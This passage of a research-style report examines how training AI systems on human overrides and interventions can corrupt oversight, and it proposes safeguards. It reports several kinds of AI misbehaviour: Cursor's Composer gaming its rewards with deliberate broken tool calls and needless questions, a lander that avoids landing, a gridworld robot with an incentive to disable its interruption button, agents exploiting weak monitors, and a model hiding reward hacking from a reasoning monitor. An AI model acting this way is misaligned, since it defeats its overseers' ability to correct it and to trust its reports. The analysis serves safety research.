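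The proposed safeguard is to check the finished model against patient outcomes, using records kept out of training. If the actions it prefers are associated with worse outcomes, the developers reject it and start again with stronger assumptions about who is capable. Because the outcomes aren't used to fit the scores, they can separately test whether agreement among clinicians has led the model to prefer the wrong actions.

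But the test can mislead if different kinds of patients get different treatments. For example, if clinicians refer the sickest patients to a cardiologist and start the drug in healthier ones, the drug will look better than it is. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the test needs statistical methods to separate a treatment's effect from the reasons for choosing it. They name several but don't develop them for their system.

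Many outcomes are also missing from the records, partly because patients get care elsewhere or change insurers. Deaths and hospital stays are the easiest outcomes to track, but slow decline, which good long-term care is supposed to prevent, is among the hardest. A gradual loss of strength may never appear in a chart. The test is weakened further if developers keep restarting until a model passes on the same records, because that model may have passed by luck.

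### Careless acceptances and shared habits

Acceptances can be misleading training data too. Singh and colleagues describe an early-career clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them. Her acceptances contain almost no information, but the model is trained on them as endorsements.

The method Singh and colleagues use to estimate capability could even favour a clinician who accepts nearly every recommendation. The system recommends the option it scores highest, so its scores will predict her choices very well, and by that measure she would look highly capable. They say that outcomes could eventually reveal the problem, but that in the early weeks her acceptances would count as much as informed ones and push the model towards whatever it already recommends. They suggest starting with small weights and looking for clinicians whose responses hardly vary.

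An AI agent trained on approvals would have the same problem. If a developer trained an agent on the clicks of Anthropic's testers, its training data would contain more than six approvals of dangerous commands for every objection.

Giving experts more weight helps only if they are right. Suppose the 15 experienced clinicians follow an outdated habit and the 35 newer ones follow a better guideline. With β0 at 0.1, the experts win by the same 15 to 10.5, even though an equal vote would have given the right answer. Singh and colleagues call this *amplification bias*. It can arise wherever capable people trained in the same region or share a workplace culture.

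How a clinic is paid can also shape expert habits. At clinics paid per visit, skilled clinicians may routinely refer heart-failure patients they could treat themselves. A model trained on their choices would learn to recommend referral, and their high capability scores would strengthen that tendency. Singh and colleagues therefore consider clinics paid for patients' results a better source of training data. But those clinics have incentives too, such as avoiding costly referrals.

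Experts can also share prejudices. If highly rated clinicians override a recommendation more often for minority patients with the same medical need, the model will learn the difference as expert judgement. The framework has no safeguard against this, and Singh and colleagues say it needs one before large-scale use. Since agreement among the experts at one clinic can't reveal a bias they share, comparing their decisions with guidelines or with decisions at other clinics might help to detect it.

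### Recommendations that disappear

Overseers can keep overriding a recommendation that a model wrongly continues to make, and those overrides may eventually correct the mistake. But if the model wrongly stops making a recommendation, the log gains no new evidence in that recommendation's favour, as also happens when a hospital removes an alert.

Singh and colleagues give the example of an organisation that has trained its clinicians to refer too few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override recommendations to refer, so the model lowers the score for referral and the system suggests it less often. Heart failure then worsens in some patients who needed a cardiologist. Their records show the decline, but nothing in them connects it to the missing recommendation.

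Everything the organisation normally monitors would show no problem. The override rate would be low because the system had stopped making the unpopular recommendation. The model's scores would agree with the clinicians' choices, and the capability estimates would have stabilised. A check of patient outcomes might also miss the problem if the harmed group was small, because the model could still do well on average.

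An alert filter can get stuck in the same way. Once the filter in the earlier example hides all the kidney alerts, next year's log will contain no responses to them. If the developers count the hidden alerts as ignored, retraining will strengthen the filter's prediction that staff will ignore them. If the developers leave them out, the training data will include nothing new about kidney alerts. Even if the hospital hired a kidney specialist who would read every one of those alerts, retraining on the log would not correct the filter.

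Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by monitoring weekly vaccine orders as well as responses to the reminder. A large fall in orders would have been visible even though the hidden reminders left no responses. Such a measure is harder to find for an alert that prevents a rare injury. Singh and colleagues recommend that developers also track what the system has stopped recommending and occasionally show low-scoring recommendations again.

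## Training a model to be overridden less

Besides training a filter to predict overrides or a preference model to learn what overseers chose instead, developers can treat each override as a penalty and train the system to minimise penalties. They do this with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually favours the actions that bring higher rewards. The system can reduce its penalties by giving better advice, but also by avoiding whatever makes people object.

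Training a model to be overridden less can reward it more for avoiding objections than for giving good advice. In the original log, the imaginary hospital's dosing adviser makes 80 errors in 1,000 recommendations. Doctors catch 60 of the errors and also reject 40 sound doses. The table compares two ways training might change the adviser.

| Adviser | Overrides | Wrong doses that doctors accept |
|---|---|---|
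| Before training | 100 | 20 |
| Makes half as many errors | 72 | 10 |
| Makes as many errors, but doctors catch only a quarter of them | 60 | 60 |

Training that counts only overrides would favour the last adviser, even though it triples the number of patients who get a wrong dose. Errors are harder to catch when they look ordinary. A doctor would probably question 9 mg of warfarin for a frail patient who needs 2 mg, but might accept 5 mg because it is a common dose. Training reinforces any change that reduces overrides, including a shift towards ordinary-looking errors, even if nobody designs the adviser to deceive.

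*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) makes the same argument about AI agents that gain reward for completing a task and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Suppose an agent gains 1 point from a forbidden shortcut if nobody notices and loses 5 points if somebody does. The agent comes out ahead on average if overseers catch the shortcut less than one time in six. Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so an agent under their supervision would gain from taking the shortcut. Baum adds that further training can make such an agent less safe, because it gets better at evading the monitor.

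### Copying a correction or penalising it

Much of the research on this kind of training comes from robotics, where a person watches a machine and takes over when it goes wrong. An override made while a system is acting is called an *intervention*.

The simplest way to train a robot is to have it copy recordings of an expert. But a robot that copies imperfectly drifts into situations that the recordings don't cover, where it makes larger mistakes. A method called HG-DAgger addresses this by letting the robot act while a person supervises. When the person takes control, the software adds their actions to the training data, and the robot learns to copy them. This resembles training the dosing adviser on the doses that doctors entered in place of its own.

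*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses an automated car to illustrate a drawback of copying. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment. It would be better for the car to avoid that situation. A robot also can't be expected to do much better than the person it copies, who may be clumsy with the controls.

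RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) uses the timing of the intervention instead. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. Because the program estimates how much reward will follow from each action, it also learns to rate earlier actions lower if they tend to lead to an intervention. The car can therefore learn to slow down sooner, even if the driver never demonstrates it. The person only has to recognise that something is going wrong, which is often easier than doing the task well.

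In simulated tasks, RLIF performed two to three times as well on average as the best version of DAgger, and its advantage grew when the expert was less skilled. In some tests, a person also supervised a real robot.

These results depend on people being more likely to intervene when the robot does badly. In many of the simulations, the overseer was a program that intervened about 95% of the time when the robot's action was worse than the expert's by more than a set margin. Few of the human overseers in earlier sections intervene nearly that reliably, and penalties from people who click out of habit would carry no information about quality.

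### Many ways to avoid an intervention

Even a reliable overseer may give a program too little information. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, explain why in mathematical terms. They describe the overseer with a function, φ(*s*, *a*), which is the probability of an intervention when the system takes action *a* in situation *s*. (Here *s* is a situation, not the catch rate.)

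A *policy* is the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. To find how often a policy leads to interventions, one multiplies φ for each combination of situation and action by how often the policy produces that combination, then adds up the results:

intervention rate = sum of *d*(*s*, *a*) × φ(*s*, *a*)

The weight *d*(*s*, *a*) is the share of time the policy spends taking action *a* in situation *s*, with later steps counting for less. The goal of training is to find a policy with the lowest intervention rate. Several policies may share that rate, and together they form the *minimal-intervention set*.

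The geometry in the title comes from treating each policy as a point whose coordinates are its weights. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, like a box in many dimensions, and the lowest part of the box corresponds to the lowest intervention rate. If the box is tilted, its lowest part is a single corner, which represents one pattern of behaviour, but if it stands level, its lowest part is a whole face, and every policy on it has the same low rate.

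How many policies avoid every intervention depends on when the overseer intervenes. If the overseer intervenes whenever the system departs from the best action, only the best policy does so. If the overseer objects only to one bad action in one situation, a huge number of policies avoid intervention, and most of them may be useless.

Suppose doctors override any warfarin dose more than a fifth above the hospital's guideline but never override a low one. A model that follows the guideline would get no overrides, but neither would one that recommends 1 mg for every patient, which would leave most of them at risk of blood clots. Training a model only to avoid overrides therefore wouldn't favor following the guideline over recommending 1 mg for everyone.

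Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative an overseer is by the largest difference in real performance between any two policies that avoid interventions. If the difference is small, any of these policies will do, but if it is large, choosing between them requires another criterion. RLIF gives them all the same reward and in theory tends towards the most random behaviour that still avoids interventions. No fixed rule for choosing among these policies works for every task, because whichever policy it selects, another would serve some possible goal better.

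The minimal-intervention set can also exclude an action that no overseer ever objects to, if that action leads to a situation where an intervention is unavoidable. This is a strength of this kind of training, and it is how the automated car can learn to slow down early.

### The lander that never landed

Pronovost and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated moon lander. A program acting as the overseer stopped the craft if it descended too fast near the ground. The craft could avoid this by landing gently or by staying away from the ground. When trained with RLIF, it learned to stay away and so didn't do its job. Its behaviour also varied considerably between training runs, as one would expect if the penalties didn't determine which option it learned. With RIFT, the researchers' proposed fix, which also keeps the program close to its earlier behaviour, it learned to land.

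In another test, the overseer compared each action with the best one available and intervened if the expected loss exceeded a threshold of 5, 3 or 1 points. RLIF worked well with the strictest threshold, 1 point, and worse as the threshold rose. The pattern was similar for a simulated running robot. In one example, the robot trained with RLIF bounced up and down while moving forward slowly.

Late interventions also made training less effective. RLIF's lander succeeded in 62% of attempts with no delay but only 1% with a delay of 32 steps, because the penalties fell on actions that had little to do with the mistake. Delays of 4 to 20 steps gave success rates between 27% and 46%, but the margins of error were about 20 percentage points either way, so these figures don't show how quickly performance declined. When a doctor corrects a dose an hour after accepting it, it is similarly hard to tell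 which recommendation was at fault.

The researchers also had the overseer miss interventions at random. RLIF succeeded in 66% of attempts when the overseer missed none and in 20% when it missed 99%, but results in between were erratic. In theory, random misses do limited damage. If an overseer catches one mistake in five, the average penalty for each mistake falls from 1 to 0.2, but the same policies still have the lowest intervention rate.

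Overseers' misses are more dangerous when they are predictable, because more policies can then get a perfect score. If doctors never check the doses for patients with kidney failure, the adviser can get all of those doses wrong without being penalized.

All the overseers in these experiments were programs, based on optimal policies or on simple physical rules. Pronovost and colleagues used no human subjects because it is hard to control when people intervene. The lander experiment shows that a trained program can satisfy an overseer without doing the task, but not how often this would happen with people. A human supervisor might have lost patience with a lander that never landed and stopped it.

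### Live training at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its models on the responses of real users. It started with Tab, a model that suggests the next change while a developer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its rewards: 0.75 if the developer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the developer rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for making a suggestion is:

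0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. Cursor wanted this because unwanted suggestions distract people. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative to the old model, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected fewer.

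A developer loses little when a coding model makes no suggestion, because they can simply type the code. But prescribers accepted only about 1% of Birmingham's allergy alerts, so applying the same rewards there would be another way to introduce suppression bias.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands for the user. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens (words and parts of words) from users' sessions, and converts the users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model, tests it, and releases it if the tests show no significant decline. The cycle is short so that the training data come from the current version or one almost identical to it. The company says that training on older data is more likely to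 push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With live training, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and delays fell by 10.3%. These improvements are modest, but many small gains can add up over repeated five-hour cycles. Cursor doesn't report margins of error or the number of users.

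Both measures of satisfaction are close to an override rate, since a developer who removes an edit or complains about it is rejecting the model's work. They can also improve when the model becomes less useful. Suppose Composer makes one edit for each of 100 tasks, and users keep 72 of the 80 edits on easy tasks and 8 of the 20 on hard ones. If the model stops attempting the hard tasks, the share of edits users keep rises from 80% to 90%, but they lose eight edits they would have wanted.

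### Two tricks that avoided penalties

Composer learned two ways to avoid difficult work. The first involved *tool calls*, the fixed-format requests it issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally left sessions with invalid tool calls out of the training data, so Composer received no penalty for them. It learned to issue a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task.

A hypothetical score shows why training encouraged broken calls. If success earns 1 point and failure loses 1, a genuine attempt at a task with a 30% chance of success averages −0.4. A broken call is excluded, so it carries no penalty. Each penalty makes the model less likely to genuinely attempt that kind of task and more likely to respond in other ways, including with broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

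Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. This was harder to correct because Cursor still wants the model to ask when a request needs clarifying, but nothing in the rewards stopped it from asking more and more. Through monitoring, Cursor noticed that the proportion of responses containing edits was falling, and it changed the reward. The company says the proportion would otherwise have fallen steeply.

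Composer's questions are equivalent to staying away from the ground, because they let it leave out the edits that users were most likely to reject. If Cursor had monitored only the rejection rate, Composer would have seemed to be improving.

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its rewards, but argue that real users also make it harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the test reveals the problem. Real users have work to finish and object when the model doesn't help them, so each attempt to cheat in effect alerts developers to a flaw in the rewards.

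This argument works well for tricks that users notice. Broken calls and needless questions waste people's time, so some users will complain or switch to another tool. But Cursor caught the excessive questions by monitoring edit rates, and it doesn't say how it found the broken calls.

The argument is much weaker for defects that users miss. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved only 39% of the silent defects in an agent's code. A model could increase the share of edits users keep and reduce complaints by learning to write code that looks finished but fails in unusual cases. Users wouldn't file a bug report until the code failed, possibly months after Composer had received its reward. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but a reward based on users' reactions can't account for defects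 they haven't noticed.

Cursor expects agents to work for longer between responses from users, who will then judge a complete result instead of a single edit. This would make some tricks less useful, since a string of questions would not produce a finished program. It would also give users much more code to check before they respond.

### Disabling the stop button

Composer avoided penalties without interfering with anyone's ability to object. A system with more control over its surroundings might also learn to prevent people from stopping it.

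This can happen even when the developer sets no penalty for interventions. Pronovost and colleagues tried this with the lander, stopping each attempt when an intervention occurred and treating that as the end of the task. The program still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. It had been earning rewards for staying close to its earlier behaviour, and it lost all the later rewards when an attempt ended early. The researchers recommend recording that somebody cut the attempt short, so that the algorithm still estimates the rewards the rest of the attempt would have earned.

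*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) sets out to design programs that learn neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. It describes a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains on half of all days, and on those days a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in. The robot then gets less reward from going outside and may learn to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from fetching boxes. A program is *safely interruptible* if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

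Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, turned the problem into a small computer game. A robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point for each step. The direct route takes 6 steps but passes through a corridor where an operator stops the robot half the time. A detour of 10 steps takes it over a button that disables the interruption. If an interrupted run is worth 0, the average scores are:

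- direct route: 0.5 × (50 − 6) + 0.5 × 0 = 22
- detour: 50 − 10 = 40

The robot earns 18 points more by taking the longer route and disabling the interruption, so it has an incentive to do this even without a wish to survive or any dislike of the operator. The incentive is even stronger in the actual game, where an interrupted robot keeps losing a point per step until the run ends after 100 steps, which brings the direct route's average down to −28.

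Even rare interruptions give the robot an incentive to take the detour. The direct route scores 44 when nobody stops the robot and the detour scores 40, so the detour has the higher average score once the chance of an interruption exceeds one in eleven. Penalising interruptions strengthens the incentive. An extra penalty of 10 points for each one lowers the direct route's average from 22 to 17 and leaves the detour's score unchanged.

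The incentive disappears if the robot learns only from the runs that nobody interrupted:

| Route | Interrupted runs count as 0 | Interrupted runs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, with a 50% chance of interruption | 22 | 44 |
| Detour that disables the interruption | 40 | 40 |

The robot now prefers the direct route, even though the operator will still stop it half the time.

### Which learning methods ignore interruptions

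Some learning algorithms get the same result without discarding any runs. *Q-learning* estimates the value of each action in each situation by assuming that the program will take the best available action at every later step. If the robot chooses to go left through the corridor but the interruption forces it up into a wall, Q-learning records the poor result under "up". It values "left" by what happens when the robot actually goes left, so the corridor keeps its full value and the robot has no reason to press the button.

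*Sarsa*, a similar algorithm, uses the action the program actually takes next, even if the operator forced it, so interruptions lower its estimate of the corridor's value. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. They also proved that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible, which is to use the action the program would have chosen instead of the one the operator forced.

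*Policy-gradient* methods don't have this property either. They make a program's choices more or less likely according to the rewards that followed, so a robot that is often interrupted on the direct route becomes less likely to take it. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all methods of this general kind could easily be made safe. Leike and colleagues list policy gradients among the methods that are not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps.

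Leike and colleagues tested a program of each type. A2C, which uses policy gradients, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, was indifferent to the interruptions, as the theory predicted. But the researchers first had to change Rainbow to record the forced move ("up") instead of the one it had chosen ("left"), because otherwise going left would have appeared to fail half the time. An override log that stores what the system proposed but not what happened after the override could cause the same mistake.

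These proofs offer little direct assurance about language models. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, as Cursor did with Tab. The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the program encounters each of a limited number of situations infinitely many times, whereas a coding agent works on different code for each user and may never see exactly the same situation twice. Orseau and Armstrong showed that an idealised agent can be safely interruptible in far more complicated worlds. This counts against the idea that any sufficiently intelligent system must resist being stopped, but their agent is impossible to build. The incentive in the robot's game requires only a system that maximises its score and can influence whether people stop it, so it could well arise with a language model.

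A developer could still leave interrupted sessions out of a language model's training data, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce another bias. Suppose the warehouse also has a 4-step shortcut through a busy loading bay. On half of the robot's trips through the bay, the operator stops it just before it hits somebody. If the developer removes those runs, the rest average 46 points, compared with 44 for the direct route. The robot learns to use the loading bay and rely on the operator to prevent accidents.

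Composer's broken tool calls had a similar effect. Leaving out sessions is safe only if the model can't influence which ones the developer leaves out, and Composer could get a session excluded by making a broken call whenever it was likely to fail.

The two lines of research also conflict. RLIF treats an intervention as evidence that the system did something wrong, whereas Orseau and Armstrong assume that the task's rewards are already correct, so the system has nothing to learn from being stopped. Which assumption is right depends on why the person intervened, and a log that records only the stop leaves that out. For example, a robot should learn from being stopped when it is about to hit somebody, but not from being carried inside because it is raining.

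### A penalty on visible reasoning

In October 2026, Google reported evidence from a related signal, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. Developers read this reasoning for signs of *reward hacking*, scoring well through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning.

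According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts, when it was probably taking more.

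The model failed to mention 11.2% of its shortcuts at the start and 36.4% by the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1).

In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline, rather than longer training alone.

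The evidence is indirect, because it comes from one small run in which no person overrode anything. But an override is also a visible sign of a problem, and a model trained to produce fewer such signs could respond in the same way.

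## Deciding whether to train on overrides, and how to limit the damage

Training on overrides may give the imaginary hospital a better dosing adviser, but it makes the override log less useful for judging that adviser. The hospital should first ask whether it relies on the log as a measure. If it does, it has to decide before the first training run what to keep out of training.

### Why training spoils the measure

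Suppose developers build 100 new versions of the adviser without using overrides, and 20 of them are better than the original. In a trial, the override rate falls for 80% of the better versions and 20% of the others. The rate therefore falls for 16 better versions and 16 others, so a version whose rate falls has a 50% chance of being better, compared with 20% for a version picked at random.

If the developers train every version until its override rate falls, all 100 pass the trial. A version that passes is then no more likely to be better than one picked at random, so the falling rate is no longer evidence of improvement.

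Training on overrides could still be the right choice, because it may also produce more good versions. If it raised their number from 20 to 60, the hospital would be better off with a random trained version than with an untrained one that had passed the trial. But the hospital would need some other measurement to know this had happened.

Singh and colleagues would train on overrides and also track the override rates of more and less capable clinicians separately. If both rates fell to the same low level, they would consider the problem roughly solved for that area of medicine. Separating the rates helps distinguish bad advice from lack of skill. However, both rates would also fall if the system simply stopped making unpopular recommendations, a danger they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper.

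Cursor's published results have a similar weakness. Its two measures of satisfaction, edits kept and dissatisfied messages, are based on the same kind of user response that it trains on. Cursor also runs separate tests before each release, including one called CursorBench, but Jackson and colleagues give no scores from them.

### What withheld data preserves

A group of five hospitals could train the adviser on the logs from four and use the fifth log to check the result. If the adviser has learned only the habits of doctors at the first four, doctors at the fifth should object more often. But if doctors at all five skip the same checks, the same errors will be missing from all five logs.

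Withholding some doctors' responses from training has the same weakness, but the group can choose the doctors who do best on seeded tests, because their overrides are the most likely to expose a new version's mistakes.

Seeded tests are a stronger check on the overseers because the tester knows the right answer, but they go out of date. In an earlier example, training left the adviser's error rate at 8% but made its errors harder to spot, so doctors caught only 25% of them and the override rate fell to 6%. If the hospital still seeded the old, obvious errors, it would measure a catch rate of 75%. Rearranging the formula for the override rate would then give:

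*e* = (override rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (6% − 4.3%) / (75% − 4.3%) ≈ 2.4%

The hospital would believe that the adviser had improved greatly, even though its error rate was still 8%. The hospital can reduce this problem by seeding errors that reviewers have confirmed in the new version.

The most direct check is to have experts review a random sample of recommendations and to keep that sample out of training. Each version of the adviser needs a fresh sample, because if developers keep choosing the version that does best on the same cases, they gradually fit the adviser to those cases.

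Withholding data is also easier to reverse than training on them, because developers can train on withheld data later but can't make data independent again once a model has learned from them.

### What it costs not to train

If developers ignore overrides, the AI keeps making errors that its overseers have already corrected. Suppose the poor adviser fails to account for antibiotics that strengthen warfarin's effect, and this causes 50 of its 300 errors in every 1,000 recommendations. Careless doctors, who catch one error in five, correct 10 of these doses and miss 40. The same happens in the next 1,000 recommendations, even though the log already contains the 10 corrections.

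Singh and colleagues add that overrides should become more informative over time, because training removes the common errors and the remaining overrides concentrate on cases the system still handles badly. Jackson and colleagues make a different argument for live data, which is that a developer can simulate a computer much more easily than they can simulate the person using it. Both arguments are reasonable if the people responding are paying attention.

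The opposite position is to keep oversight signals out of training. Its best support here is the Google result that Cheng quotes, in which penalising the model's written reasoning probably hid shortcuts instead of preventing them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Overrides are a different signal, but developers need at least one sign of trouble that training hasn't weakened.

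Separating the correction in an override from the objection makes the two positions easier to reconcile. When a doctor changes 5 mg to 3 mg, developers can use the correction by training the adviser to recommend 3 mg for similar patients. If they penalise the adviser only because somebody objected, they reward anything that prevents objections. A sensible default is to train on corrections that someone has checked, and to keep seeded tests, monitors' warnings and stops that came without a correction for measurement. Even this makes the override rate a less useful measure of reliability, since an adviser that copies doctors' preferences will also get fewer overrides.

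Developers can also fix errors without training. The Boston team repaired the digoxin alert after reading clinicians' comments. If the dosing adviser misses antibiotics because it never receives the list of new drugs, connecting that list will help more than training would.

### Train only on reviewed cases

The first safeguard is to let experts decide which overrides enter the training data. The poor adviser's log contains 100 overrides, and in 40 of them a careless doctor rejected a sound dose. Expert review removes those 40. The experts should also check the doctor's replacement dose in the other 60.

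Reviewing only overrides would still leave out the 240 errors that doctors accepted. In its earlier review, the hospital found 48 of these in a sample of 180 acceptances. If reviewers write down the right dose for each, developers can train on 108 confirmed errors instead of 60. They would count each sampled acceptance five times, as in the estimate of the error rate, so that the training data reflect the whole log.

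The evidence for this safeguard is indirect. Experts at Vanderbilt rejected a suggestion derived from the hospital's log that would have hidden an urgent alert about suicidal patients. This shows the value of checking what software learns from overrides, but the experts were judging proposed rules rather than individual training examples.

Cost is the main weakness. Experts can review hundreds of cases, but not the hundreds of thousands that Singh and colleagues expect a clinic network to collect. Reviewers also disagree, as they did in Seoul, and the model will learn any mistake they share. The hospital should train on a random part of the reviewed cases and keep the rest for measurement.

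### Weight overseers by seeded tests

Developers who want to use unreviewed responses can give more weight to doctors who have shown on seeded tests that they can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Unlike the capability scores that Singh and colleagues propose, these tests don't favour people who agree with the model, because the right answers don't come from the model.

The catch rate (*s*) and false-override rate (*f*) determine how much evidence a response gives about whether the recommendation was wrong. An override multiplies the odds of a wrong recommendation by *s* / *f*, and an acceptance multiplies them by (1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*). The table applies this to an adviser that is wrong 30% of the time.

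| Doctor | *s* | *f* | Chance that an overridden dose was wrong | Chance that an accepted dose was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| Careless | 20% | 5.7% | 60% | 27% |
| Accepts by habit | 5% | 5% | 30% | 30% |

The careless doctor's overrides contain some information, but the acceptances contain almost none. The habitual accepter's responses are useless for training, because the chance of an error is 30% whether that doctor accepts or overrides.

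The airport screeners' results offer some support for using such scores, but a score based on only 20 seeded errors is imprecise. Skill also varies by subject, so a good score on warfarin is weak evidence of skill with insulin.

Seeded errors alone would also miss the nurse practitioner who refers patients for lack of confidence, because that nurse may recognise every bad recommendation and still reject a good one. The problem appears in *f* only if the hospital measures *f* separately for the treatment in question. No weighting can correct an error that the testers and all the doctors overlook.

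### Show hidden recommendations at random

When a model stops making a recommendation, overseers can no longer accept or override it. Developers can collect these responses again by showing overseers a small random share of the recommendations the model would have withheld.

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes how the online payments company Stripe does this. Its model gave each payment a fraud score and blocked those above 50. When the company trained a new model the same way a year later, the results were much worse. Manapat thinks the drop was too large to be explained by the changes in fraudsters' methods over that year. The first model had blocked the payments most likely to be fraudulent, so nobody found out whether they were, and the second model couldn't learn from them.

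Stripe's remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked and see whether the cardholders disputed them. Each of these payments gets a weight of 20, because it represents 20 payments that the model would have blocked. In Manapat's made-up example, 100,000 payments score above the blocking threshold of 50, the company lets 5,000 of them through, and 4,000 prove fraudulent. That implies 80,000 fraudulent payments above the threshold. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below it, so the model catches about 89% of all fraud (80,000 / 90,000). Developers can train the next model on the same payments with the same weights.

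The general method is *inverse-probability weighting*, which counts each case as 1 divided by its chance of being shown. A hospital can apply it to the filter that hid 5,000 kidney alerts, including 300 that patients needed. If the software shows a random 2% of these alerts, clinicians see 100. If reviewers judge five of those necessary, each counts as 50, so the hospital estimates that patients needed 250 of the 5,000 alerts.

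With only five cases, the true number could be from about 80 to 560. The filter is therefore hiding alerts patients need, but five cases are too few to estimate closely how many. Showing 10% would add 400 interruptions, but if reviewers found 30 needed alerts among 500, the range would narrow to about 200 to 420.

Random display works better for Stripe than it would for the hospital, because cardholders eventually report many of the frauds. Clinicians who dismiss kidney alerts by habit will also dismiss those shown at random, so the hospital needs reviewers or patient outcomes to find out which alerts mattered.

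Manapat also recommends letting through more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few of those with the highest scores. This limits the money lost by deliberately letting fraud through. The same approach would be risky for an alert filter, because its score predicts whether a clinician will accept an alert, not whether the patient needs it. The filter would be most certain about the kidney alerts that clinicians always dismiss, so it would show those least often. Showing alerts very rarely also makes estimates unstable, because one needed alert shown with a probability of 0.1% counts as 1,000 needed alerts.

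When the dosing adviser uses random display, it should also choose only among doses that the hospital's guideline allows. An unnecessary alert wastes a few seconds, but a doctor may accept a bad dose.

### Stay close to an earlier policy

When several policies avoid every override, developers need another reason to prefer one. RIFT, or Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning, uses the system's behaviour before training. Pronovost and colleagues train the system to maximise:

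sum over steps of γ^*t* × [−φ(*s*, *a*) − ω × D(new policy, earlier policy)]

The first term in the brackets is the penalty for an intervention, where φ is the probability of an intervention in situation *s* after action *a*. D measures how much the new policy's probabilities differ from the earlier policy's in that situation, and is zero if they are the same. The weight ω sets how heavily a difference is penalized. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less.

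For a single decision, the best policy multiplies each option's earlier probability by exp(−φ/ω), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose that for one kind of patient the adviser used to recommend 5 mg of warfarin 60% of the time, 7 mg 30% of the time and 1 mg 10% of the time. The right dose is 5 mg, and doctors always override 7 mg but never 5 mg or 1 mg. With ω at 0.1, the 7 mg option almost disappears, and the adviser now recommends 5 mg about 86% of the time and 1 mg about 14%.

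RLIF, which has no earlier policy to fall back on, would tend towards an even split between 5 mg and 1 mg. RIFT does much better, but it preserves errors that nobody objects to, and it has made the dangerously low dose slightly more common.

In the simulated moon lander, RIFT was far more reliable than RLIF:

| Condition | RLIF succeeds | RIFT succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions on time | 62% | 99% |
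| Interventions 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Overseer misses 99% of the moments to intervene | 20% | 95% |
| A needless intervention in 80% of attempts | 47% | 92% |
| A needless intervention in 99% of attempts | 59% | 61% |

The last row shows that RIFT's advantage nearly vanishes when almost every attempt ends in a needless stop. Such a stop cuts the attempt short, so the program learns nothing from the steps that would have followed.

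RIFT also depends on a useful earlier policy. In most tests, that policy came from copying a program that already did the task well. As a counterexample, Pronovost and colleagues trained the earlier policy only to avoid interventions. It landed in nearly half of attempts, and RIFT made no meaningful difference. Staying close to this policy added no information, because it had learned only from the interventions.

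This matters for a hospital that retrains every month. If it keeps each version close to the previous one, it will soon be using a policy that already reflects years of overrides. It would be safer to keep returning to a version built from guidelines or reviewed cases. Pronovost and colleagues also prove only that RIFT's ideal solution can't have a higher intervention rate than the earlier policy, and that solution can still do the task badly. They measured success separately, without the overseer, which is how they discovered that RLIF's lander wasn't landing. Their tests also involved no human overseers.

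### Leave interrupted runs out

The fifth safeguard is to leave interrupted runs out of the training data for systems that act over many steps, such as coding agents and robots. This gives the system less reason to prevent people from stopping it, as in the robot game described earlier.

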